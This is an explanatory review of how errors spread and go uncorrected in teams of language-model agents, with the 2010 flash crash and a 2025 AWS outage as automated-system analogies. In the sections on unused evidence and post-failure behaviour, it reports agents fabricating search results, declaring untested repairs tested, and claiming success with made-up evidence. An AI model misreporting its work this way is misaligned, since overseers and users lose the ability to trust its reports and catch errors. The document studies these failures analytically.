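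The team's structure affected how fast the claim spread. In chains, the claim moved forward one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, it reached all the workers soon after the central agent adopted it. When all agents read one shared conversation, it reached the whole team within three messages.

These results probably overstate the effect of an ordinary mistake. Developers train language models to follow their standing instructions, so the first agent had a strong reason to accept the notice. The experiment is more like a team working from an outdated configuration file than one in which an agent misreads a page.

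Xie and colleagues found that a false claim spread much further from the central agent of a star-shaped team than from a worker. They tested two teams of four agents, one in LangGraph and one in CrewAI. From the central agent, the claim reached 100% of agents in both teams, but from a worker it reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If these percentages are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the paper, a claim planted in a worker reached less than one agent on average. In many runs, apparently, not even that worker repeated it.

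The contagion model does not explain such a large gap. With the values fitted to a star, a worker's claim would usually reach the centre within two rounds and the other workers soon afterwards. The model uses the same β for every link, but workers may well be more likely to accept instructions from their supervisor than the supervisor is to accept their reports.

Xie and colleagues also argue that a team becomes harder to correct as a false claim becomes established. When they intervened at step 2, the team had produced one erroneous round on average, compared with 3.9 at step 6. But this measure counts the errors made before the correction, so it would increase with delay even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

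### Measuring each agent's response separately

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), a method that drops the assumption that every agent and link behaves alike.

1. The researchers run a team twice on the same question under the same conditions, once with a planted error and once without.
2. Another language model, the observer, compares the two versions of each agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.
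3. From many such pairs, a regression estimates how the planted error and the preceding agents' outputs change what each agent receives.
4. A second regression estimates how a change in an agent's input changes its output.
5. REPA combines these estimates along the workflow to predict how much the final answer will change.

If an agent corrects the error, its outputs in the runs with and without the error are much the same and differ less than its inputs did, whereas an agent that builds on the error may increase the difference.

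An example with invented numbers, all on one scale, shows how the estimates combine. A planted error changes a research agent's input by 0.6, and the agent passes on half of this change, 0.3, to a writer and a checker. The writer passes on 90% of the change it receives, or 0.27, and the checker passes on 20%, or 0.06. The editor's input reflects 70% of the change in the writer's text and 30% of the change in the checker's, which gives 0.189 + 0.018, or about 0.21. More than 90% of the change that reaches the editor came through the writer, so the writer is the first place to look for an improvement.

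In matrix form, REPA adds up the paths with the sum

I + W + W² + … + W^L

where W describes one step from agent to agent and L is the number of steps in the longest path. If an agent acts several times, REPA treats each turn as a separate point in the workflow. A discussion with three rounds then becomes a longer one-way network. Every such network has a spectral radius of 0, but this causes no difficulty, because REPA adds up a finite number of steps and doesn't ask whether growth would continue forever.

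Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on questions that require facts from several documents, using three Qwen models and six workflows. They had not used these questions to fit the method. They compared REPA with a regression that predicts the change in the final answer directly from the planted error.

| Measure, across the three models | REPA | Direct regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation between predicted and measured response | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.36 to 0.58 |
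| Average absolute error, on scales from 0 to 1 | 0.22 to 0.24 | 0.25 to 0.26 |

REPA is much better than the direct regression at ranking situations by how strongly the error affects the answer, but only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect. Some of its advantage in ranking may come from taking into account where the error enters, since the direct regression uses one formula for each workflow regardless of entry point. An error given to every agent does far more damage than one given to a single agent, so this information alone could improve the ranking considerably.

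In a wider test on ten sets of questions, from DNA to blockchain, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the average error from 0.02 to 0.49.

The scores also depend on the observer. In the prediction experiments, the observer was given a description of the planted error and told not to use it as evidence, which may have influenced the scores. Yu and colleagues later compared their chosen observer with other models and found good agreement on factual errors and weaker agreement on invented content. That check used a different scoring procedure, and they acknowledge that it does not validate the earlier measurements.

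REPA also assumes that an agent's response is proportional to the change in its input. A language model might repeat a date that is wrong by one year but reject one that is wrong by a thousand, and a single coefficient would describe neither response well.

### The risk an agent inherits

REPA predicts how a team will respond to an error of known size, but after a real task, nobody knows whether there was an error. For this case, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the record of a completed run to estimate how likely each agent is to be wrong.

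In an earlier method called PropUQ-MAS, a doubtful message can raise the estimated risk of the agent that receives it but can never lower it. Ganguly and colleagues object that an agent may also notice a mistake and correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Their model therefore uses separate effects for correct and incorrect senders. For one sender and one receiver it is

log-odds that the receiver is wrong = b + (1 − q) × c + q × w

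The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The term b reflects signs of uncertainty in the receiver's output, and q is the estimated risk that the sender is wrong. A small neural network takes the exchange as input and outputs c, the effect if the sender is correct, and w, the effect if the sender is wrong. The receiver's estimated risk then becomes q for the next agent.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the receiver's own output suggests a 30% risk and the sender is 80% likely to be wrong. If the receiver has followed the message, c might be −0.5 and w might be 2, which raises the receiver's risk to 66%. If it has rejected the message, c might be 1 and w might be −1, which lowers its risk to 19%. The same unreliable sender can therefore raise or lower the receiver's estimated risk, depending on whether the receiver followed or rejected the message.

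Ganguly and colleagues tested this on teams of four agents. Their main measure is the probability that the method rates a wrong final answer as riskier than a correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The method scored about 0.05 higher on average than PropUQ-MAS. In teams that worked in sequence, it averaged 0.655 when it followed risk through several agents, up from 0.631 when it used only the sender's own signs of uncertainty. The gain was small but appeared in all nine combinations of model and question set.

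The method can't provide a warning in advance, because it needs the receiver's reply to determine how the receiver used the message. The tests used small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might correct each other more often. The estimated effects are statistical associations, so a negative w means that receivers in similar exchanges were often right, but it doesn't prove that they corrected the sender.

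### When another agent corrects the error

Adding agents can improve accuracy when their mistakes are independent. For example, if three agents each answer correctly 80% of the time, a majority of them is correct 89.6% of the time. But if all three rely on the same misread web page, they can all make the same mistake, and voting won't correct it.

When Yu and colleagues gave the same planted error to every agent that read the shared material, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents still had the correct version, and the group usually reached the same result as it had without the error. The largest model had the highest accuracy without planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when every agent received one.

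Differences between the two experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from the six frameworks, where a claim planted in one agent usually reached the whole team. In the six frameworks, the claim started with the first or central agent, and the others may have had no independent information about the data source. The experiments also measured different things, since a team can repeat a false claim and still answer the question correctly. Together, they suggest that extra agents help most when they have their own access to the evidence, and much less when they know the facts only from one another.

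Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the broadest comparison of single agents and teams. They tested 260 configurations of nine models on six benchmarks, with the same tools and an equal total budget for single agents and teams. They used four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs together without comparing them.
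- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents exchange messages directly.

The table shows how much the success rates of the worst and best kinds of team differed from a single agent's. The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in finance is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

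| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. The financial tasks divide more naturally than the Minecraft tasks, since one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. In one Minecraft case, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and made the wall in three turns. A centralised team had different agents handle the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, and it used much of its budget on messages.

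Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The exact threshold may not hold for newer systems, because it comes from models released in 2025 or earlier and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration.

The gains in finance are also not clear evidence of error correction. The independent agents improved by 57% without reading each other's work, which means much of the benefit came from searching in parallel. The orchestrator's checks may explain some of the remaining difference, but its better division of the work may too. The poor performance of independent agents elsewhere doesn't count against voting, because the system joined their outputs without comparing them and so couldn't choose a majority answer.

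### The error amplification figures

The best-known figures from Kim and colleagues are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Readers can easily misread the first figure to mean that one mistake becomes about 17, or that independent teams fail 17 times as often.

The study defines two kinds of amplification, one of which is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. This ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, a single agent succeeds on 46.6% of tasks and an independent team on 37.0%, so their failure rates are 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. Even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.87.

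The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the other measure, which estimates how much extra computation coordination failures cause. The estimate is based on an analysis of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A single agent has a value of 1 by definition, hybrid teams have 5.1 and decentralised teams 7.8. The figures don't measure a team's total work either, since independent teams used only 58% more tokens than single agents.

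Teams of independent agents have the highest amplification figure in Kim and colleagues' study, 17.2, although they are the only teams in it whose agents can't spread a false claim to each other. Independent agents never read each other's messages, so every entry of their communication matrix A in the contagion model would be 0. One agent's mistake can survive into the combined output because nothing removes it, but it can't make another agent wrong. Kim and colleagues' explanation for the 17.2, "unchecked error propagation", therefore can't mean that errors spread between agents.

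Kim and colleagues also tested whether amplification helps predict a team's success. Once their regression included other measures of coordination, amplification did not significantly predict success, either alone (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). They conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between kinds of team better than the spread of errors does. Errors may still affect success, but this measure added no detectable information to the regression.

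The other coordination measures added little too. A simple regression on the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in success on held-out configurations. The full version, with 20 parameters, explained 37.3%, and its result varied by about 17 percentage points between splits of the data. The full version was more useful for choosing between a single agent and the four kinds of team, where it picked the best option for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a regression on capability alone.

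## Why mistakes go uncorrected and surface late

When one agent in a team adopts a false claim, another agent can still correct it, but only if several things go right. In the purchasing team, the research agent misread a web page and reported that the manufacturer had stopped making a part. A correction would need the following:

1. Evidence against the claim has to exist, such as a current price list that still includes the part.
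2. The evidence has to reach an agent. The price list is no help if nobody on the team opens it.
3. The agent has to use the evidence, which means noticing that the list contradicts the report and acting on it.
4. The false claim has to go. If the planning agent only picks a different substitute, the shared record still treats the part as discontinued, and the next plan will start from there.

If each of the four conditions holds 70% of the time once the earlier ones hold (an invented figure), the team corrects the claim only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

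Wang and colleagues use a small model, also with illustrative numbers, to show how much correction matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If agents never correct anything, about 11% of runs get through 100 steps without failing. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 64% do. Halving the rate of new errors without adding correction would raise the share only from 11% to 31%.

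### Reading 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, and these runs show where correction fails. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a benchmark for methods that trace failures to their source, and involved questions that often need web research. These 88 runs cover two systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of specialists for each question.

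A separate instance of Claude, a language model, read each run in full and filled in 38 fields under a written protocol. The central field is the origin, which the protocol defines as the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. Other fields record the step where the failure became visible, any earlier evidence against the error, who noticed a problem and what they did about it. Readers can check each step number against the run. The study had no human check, however, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one might change some of the labels for kinds of error. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the runs.

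In the Who&When runs, the mistake that led to the failure came a median of 18% of the way through the run. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, a gap of 67% of the run's length. The average gap was 17.9 steps, and the longest was 126.

The error most often began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information (42% of all 95 runs). In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped something it had observed. Ten CaptainAgent runs went wrong before the specialists started, because the manager gave them a garbled version of the task or a different task.

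People had already marked the decisive error in each Who&When run, the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Claude did not use these labels when it identified where each failure began, so they offer a partial check on its work. Claude chose the marked step in 40 of the 88 runs. It chose an earlier step in 37, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the marked step acted on. It chose a later step in the other 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the marked error and a different one caused the failure.

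### What "early" means

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found a similar pattern in single agents that write software through a command line. They examined 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs, covering 89 tasks, seven models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) and three software frameworks. A language model drafted the labels, but two people independently reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels. The reviewers agreed closely, scoring 0.78 to 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

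The researchers marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the step after which they saw no successful recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were about steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The time left for recovery was often shorter than the gap between the first two medians. Within a single run, the median interval between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, although 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten.

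*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes *Traverse*, a dataset in which people labelled the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps. The median first mistake came at step 14, 7 or 2.5, depending on the set of tasks.

In all three studies, the error comes early, and in the first two the symptom appears late. This doesn't prove that agents are especially error-prone at the start, because the first of several mistakes tends to come early even when mistakes are equally likely at every step. If a run contains three mistakes at random points, the median position of the first is about 21% of the way through. If every step has a 10% chance of a mistake, the median first mistake comes at step 7.

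Errors also make runs longer, so they seem to start earlier as a share of the run. For example, the chat agent that renamed its own account spent 81 turns waiting. If someone had stopped it after ten, its two errors would have come proportionally much later in the run.

MAST, the best-known classification of failures in agent teams, can't be used to determine when mistakes surface. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from a close analysis of 150 runs, and their full dataset contains over 1,600 runs from seven frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: problems in the system's specification or design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. The modes include repeating a step, stopping too early and failing to ask for clarification.

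These labels describe what went wrong but not when the error entered. When Wang and colleagues applied them to their own runs, "incorrect verification" fitted 44 runs whose errors had five kinds of origin, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and 6 corrupted handovers. In each case a check had passed faulty work, but what it should have examined differed with the origin of the error. MAST is therefore compatible with errors that enter early and show symptoms late, but it is not independent evidence of this pattern. Wang and colleagues also point out that three annotators measured their agreement on only 15 runs, and that a language model labelled the full dataset.

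### Errors that leave no evidence

In 27 of the 95 runs, nothing before the visible failure contradicted the error, so the agents had nothing to correct it with.

Zhao and colleagues describe a GPT-5 agent that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. By step 6 it could no longer recover, but it received no error until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. Printing the current folder would have shown the problem at any time, but an agent may get such evidence only if it looks for it.

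Damaged messages can also go unnoticed, because an agent that receives half a report may have no way to tell that the rest is missing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately introduced communication faults between agents, such as incomplete messages. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent.

A plausible wrong value is also harder to notice than an error message. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged explicit tool errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

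### Evidence that doesn't reach the right agent

The other 68 of the 95 runs contained evidence against the error, and the published counts imply that this evidence reached at least one agent in 67 of them. Evidence may get lost more often than this, because the study could count only evidence that appears in the recorded run, and most of that is text that some agent wrote or received. For example, a price list that no agent opened would not appear in the record.

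In the message-fault experiment, according to Wang and colleagues' account, teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks when messages were faulty, compared with about 3% for teams arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy. Information in the flat teams could reach its destination by another path, but the extra paths can also carry false claims.

Agents that share less may lose evidence in other ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST is based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of its failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. But an agent with a private context can't correct another agent's mistake using evidence that the other agent never shares.

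### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Agents acted on the contradicting evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 60 runs (88%), the evidence went unused. In 41 of these, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already present when the error entered.

In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues found a similar lapse in a published run of HyperAgent, a team of coding agents, as it repaired a slider in a plotting library. One agent ran a test that opened an interactive window, so the only output was an unrelated message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem was solved, ending its report with "The above output is just an example". The planning agent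 accepted the report, declared the repair tested and ended the task.

An agent can also notice evidence and misread it. Zhao and colleagues describe a Gemini agent that had to create a shared folder. It tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got a message that `sudo` was not found. It concluded that it lacked permission, although the location of its home folder suggests that it already had administrator rights. It eventually created the folder in the wrong place, checked the folder's permissions, found them correct and did not notice that the location was wrong.

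Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to ignoring, forgetting or misinterpreting available information, and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or ability. The largest single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. Similarly, a large share of the wrong decisions in the 95-run study were made with adequate information, although the two studies define their categories differently.

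Working in a team can also make it harder for agents to use evidence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams that estimated probabilities for a series of markets. In one case, agents criticised each other's estimates, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

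These examples all come from cases that went wrong, as do all 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied. If agents ignored just as much evidence in successful runs, ignoring it would not explain the failures. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found that error signals appeared at nearly the same rate in both, 74% and 72%. But agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones.

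Part of that difference arises because the study counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. Half of the failed runs had reached that point by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16, so many agents had no signal to respond to in time. Harder tasks may also make signals harder to interpret. Still, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs.

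Poor checking also distinguishes failed runs from successful ones, but less clearly than a count of failures alone would suggest. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST labels to both failed and successful runs of agents that carry out investigations.

| Model | Incorrect verification in failed runs | Incorrect verification in successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
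| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

This label had the largest gap of any failure mode for all three models. But half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs had the same defect, so finding it in a failed run is not enough to explain the failure.

### Responses that leave the error in place

The wrong state may survive even when someone notices a problem. In the 95-run study, a deviation was flagged in 29 runs (31%). The agent that made the error or its orchestrator flagged it in 17 of these runs, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in only 3. In 14 other runs, an agent expressed some uncertainty, but nobody acted on it.

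The agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. Only four of these responses removed any of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. In a typical case, an orchestrator noticed that its team was stuck in a loop and changed the next action. But it kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop soon returned in a slightly different form.

The study found no successful responses, but its design almost guarantees that result. The sample contains only failed runs, and the origin is by definition a fault whose consequences reached the failure. If a response had removed the wrong state completely, the run might have succeeded, or Claude would have chosen a different fault as the origin. In most of the 11 runs where Claude's origin came after the human-labelled step, the agents had repaired an earlier error. The result shows how corrections failed in these runs,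 but not how often agents' corrections fail in general.

The chat agent, whose run was not part of the sample, shows how a wrong belief can last even when an agent doesn't try a new plan. After some guessed web addresses and searches led nowhere, it wrote "Hi Alex" to a colleague called Mike Chen. The evidence against its belief was on the screen, where the user directory listed two people called Alex Turner and the conversation header showed Mike Chen's name. The agent checked neither and kept waiting. A new plan, such as sending a reminder in the same conversation, would still have reached the wrong person.

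Zhao and colleagues measured what coding agents did after they could no longer recover. The last two columns show how the remaining steps were divided among kinds of behaviour and how long each kind lasted.

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of all remaining steps | Median remaining steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
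| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem knew something was wrong but misdiagnosed it. Each repair could look reasonable, which may be why they kept going for so long. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. A long repair is therefore a warning sign, although some longer attempts may have involved harder problems.

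Made-up evidence also helps to explain why failures surface late, because it hides errors from anyone who relies on the agent's report. It appeared in 26% of failed runs, including some where another behaviour took up most of the remaining steps. In 84% of the runs where it appeared, it began at or after the point of no recovery, when the agent could no longer repair the error.

### Final answers that no agent produced

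Wang and colleagues repeatedly found Magentic-One runs that crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a routine request from the orchestrator to its language model. The crash was unrelated to the agents' reasoning, but it ended any remaining chance of correction. The surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

They searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs for this crash. It appeared in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, 25 of which ended with such an answer, and in none of the 126 CaptainAgent runs. This result doesn't depend on Claude's annotations. In 21 of the 25 runs, the benchmark's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the one that browses the web.

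About 16 of the 95 annotated runs ended this way. The errors Claude found in them may be real, but nobody can tell whether the agents would have corrected them if the runs had continued. These runs may therefore make the agents look worse at correcting errors than they were.

### Which controls could have reached the errors

For each run, Claude also judged which kinds of control would have had access to both the evidence of the error and the faulty part of the system. Several could qualify, and Claude chose the most direct one.

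| Control | Runs in which it would have reached the error | Runs in which it was the most direct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task, limits and permissions fixed at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule that stops a stalled run | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
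| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Tests of the result | 20 (21%) | 8 |

Recording sources was most often the best direct control because it would have kept many fabrications out of the team's memory. For the chat agent, Wang and colleagues suggest banning changes to the user directory, checking the recipient's name, and calling for help after a set number of identical waiting turns.

Restoring an agent's memory to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same error again. Something other than the saved memory would also have to detect the error and trigger the restoration.

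Claude made these judgements in hindsight, with access to each complete run and the information that it had failed. A judge working during the run would have neither advantage. Wang and colleagues also did not rerun any task with a control in place. Zhao and colleagues tested how much hindsight matters by giving another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the beginnings of 600 coding runs, half of them failures, and asking whether recovery was already impossible. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it identified only 18.2% of the lost runs when given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before recovery had become impossible.

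## Recorded failures in which automated systems drove one another

Public records of the US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 and the Amazon Web Services disruption of October 2025 trace how one automated system's action changed what the next one did. The systems were programs following fixed rules that people had written, not modern AI agents, so the two cases can't be used to estimate how often language-model agents fail. They are useful for studying the structure of the feedback, which can be the same whether a program applies a formula or reads a chat message. Public accounts of language-model agents at work are less precise. The two described here, about an office shop and a missing mailing list, concern events of 2025.

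### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points and regained most of the loss within minutes. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of that account and adds an analysis of trades in the E-mini market, where the regulators' staff said the trouble began.

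An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. Several participants reacted to one another in this market:

- A selling program had to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for a mutual fund company. It read the trading volume of the previous minute and aimed to sell 9% of that amount, whatever the price. The regulators' staff left the company unnamed, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed.
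- High-frequency traders bought and sold very quickly and avoided holding many contracts for long.
- Arbitrageurs compared the E-mini with shares and funds that should move with it, bought whichever was cheaper and sold the other.
- The exchange's own software watched for orders that would move the price too far, and could pause trading.

The events then ran as follows:

1. At 2:32 p.m. the program began to sell. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries, longer-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the contracts.
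2. The arbitrageurs sold shares and index funds at the same time, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
3. High-frequency traders passed contracts among themselves. Each of these trades added to the volume that the selling program read a minute later.
4. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The waiting orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.
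5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

The program still had about 40,000 contracts left when the pause came, so the fall didn't end because the selling was complete.

Many individual shares recovered later than the E-mini. Some investors had placed stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price falls to a set level. These orders can form their own loop, because each fall triggers sales that push the price down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders and programs made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini and most shares were back near their earlier prices.

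### How selling could speed up selling

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economist's commentary on the regulators' findings, gives the simplest interpretation: the first sales raised trading volume, the higher volume made the program sell faster, and this feedback caused the crash.

A small model shows what this loop needs in order to grow. Let B be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program. Let m be the number of times that each contract it sells changes hands within the minute, including the first sale. The total volume V then follows

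V(t) = B + 0.09 × m × V(t−1)

so the loop gain is 0.09m. The values of m below are only illustrations.

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Loop gain | What happens to the volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.09 | Levels off 10% above B |
| 5 | 0.45 | Levels off 82% above B |
| 10 | 0.90 | Levels off at ten times B |
| 12 | 1.08 | Keeps growing, eventually by 8% a minute |

If every buyer keeps the contracts, the 9% rule barely affects its own pace of selling. The feedback becomes strong only when other programs resell the same contracts many times, which the person who chose the 9% could not control.

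The intermediaries had good reason to resell. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net on that day or the three days before. The selling program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute on average, so it could have filled this capacity in just over two minutes.

Pacing sales as a share of recent volume is less cautious than it can look. A busy market usually has plenty of buyers, but contracts that pass between fast traders add to volume without adding anyone who wants to keep them. The program also ignored the price, so it didn't slow down as the price fell. A rule that sold less as the price dropped would have damped the loop.

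### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staff took almost five months to explain a crash that lasted minutes. The CFTC's official list of the documents, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, dates the preliminary findings 18 May and the full findings 30 September. The two commissions expressed no view on their staff's conclusions. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) said that "there was no one culprit". He pointed out that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and that sellers were already struggling to find buyers before the program started.

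Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' holdings rose and fell with the price from second to second, and that this pattern was the same during the crash as on the previous three days, while the pattern of slower market makers changed. In a 2014 version of their paper, they wrote that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading immediately, ahead of slower participants. If so, their usual way of trading did more harm than usual because the market around them had changed.

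The regulators' staff based their description of the E-mini market partly on an early version of this paper, so the paper does not independently confirm their account.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*, argue that the crash happened because arbitrage between markets broke down, so a large seller in one market had to rely on the buyers in that market alone. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they write that prices had already diverged between trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first. They call the evidence suggestive. In the regulators' account, by contrast, arbitrageurs did harm by carrying the selling from one market to another. The two accounts could both be right about different moments in the crash.

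Accounts differ on what the selling program did. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market-data company Nanex claimed that the seller never used orders that could execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price. Easley and co-authors found signs of unusually one-sided trading in the hours before the crash, which would make the program a trigger in an already fragile market. The US government alleged that the trader Navinder Sarao helped cause the crash by spoofing, or placing orders without intending to fill them. Other researchers dispute this.

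Almost six years later, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* treated the cause as unsettled. The size of the order, the 9% rule, the disappearance of buyers and the pause are on record. The claim that the program's response to volume caused the crash is an inference, because nobody can repeat the afternoon with a different selling rule.

### How Amazon's updates deleted a working address

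The second case began with a conflict between two copies of the same program. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, explained it in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs reach DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can answer.

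AWS changes these addresses often, as machines fail or are added, and had automated the work. A program called the Planner monitored the machines and regularly produced a new plan, a list of those that should receive traffic. AWS ran three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed. Each copy picked up the latest plan and wrote it into the DNS records, one service address after another.

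Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use. It was, so the Enactor began to apply it, but it had to retry several addresses and fell far behind.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of these and quickly updated all the addresses.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
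5. At the same moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that result was now out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. Every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

Deleting the old plan in the sixth step would have been harmless if the first Enactor had not put it back into service in the fifth. The first Enactor acted on an outdated check, much as the ordering agents in the warehouse acted on yesterday's stock figure. Belter and Głąbowski hope to prevent this kind of mistake in mobile networks by rechecking a decision's assumptions just before execution.

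A single wrong deletion caused the failure. No error grew over these six steps, so they are not an example of compounding. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that blocked all three Enactors from applying any further plan, so the automation could not repair the error.

AWS engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records after 50 minutes and restored the records after about two and a half hours. AWS had published the full sequence of events by 23 October. This was much faster than the investigation in the stock-market case, but AWS owned all the programs and their logs, while the regulators had to piece together the actions of competing firms. The published account is AWS's own, and it doesn't explain the first Enactor's unusual delay.

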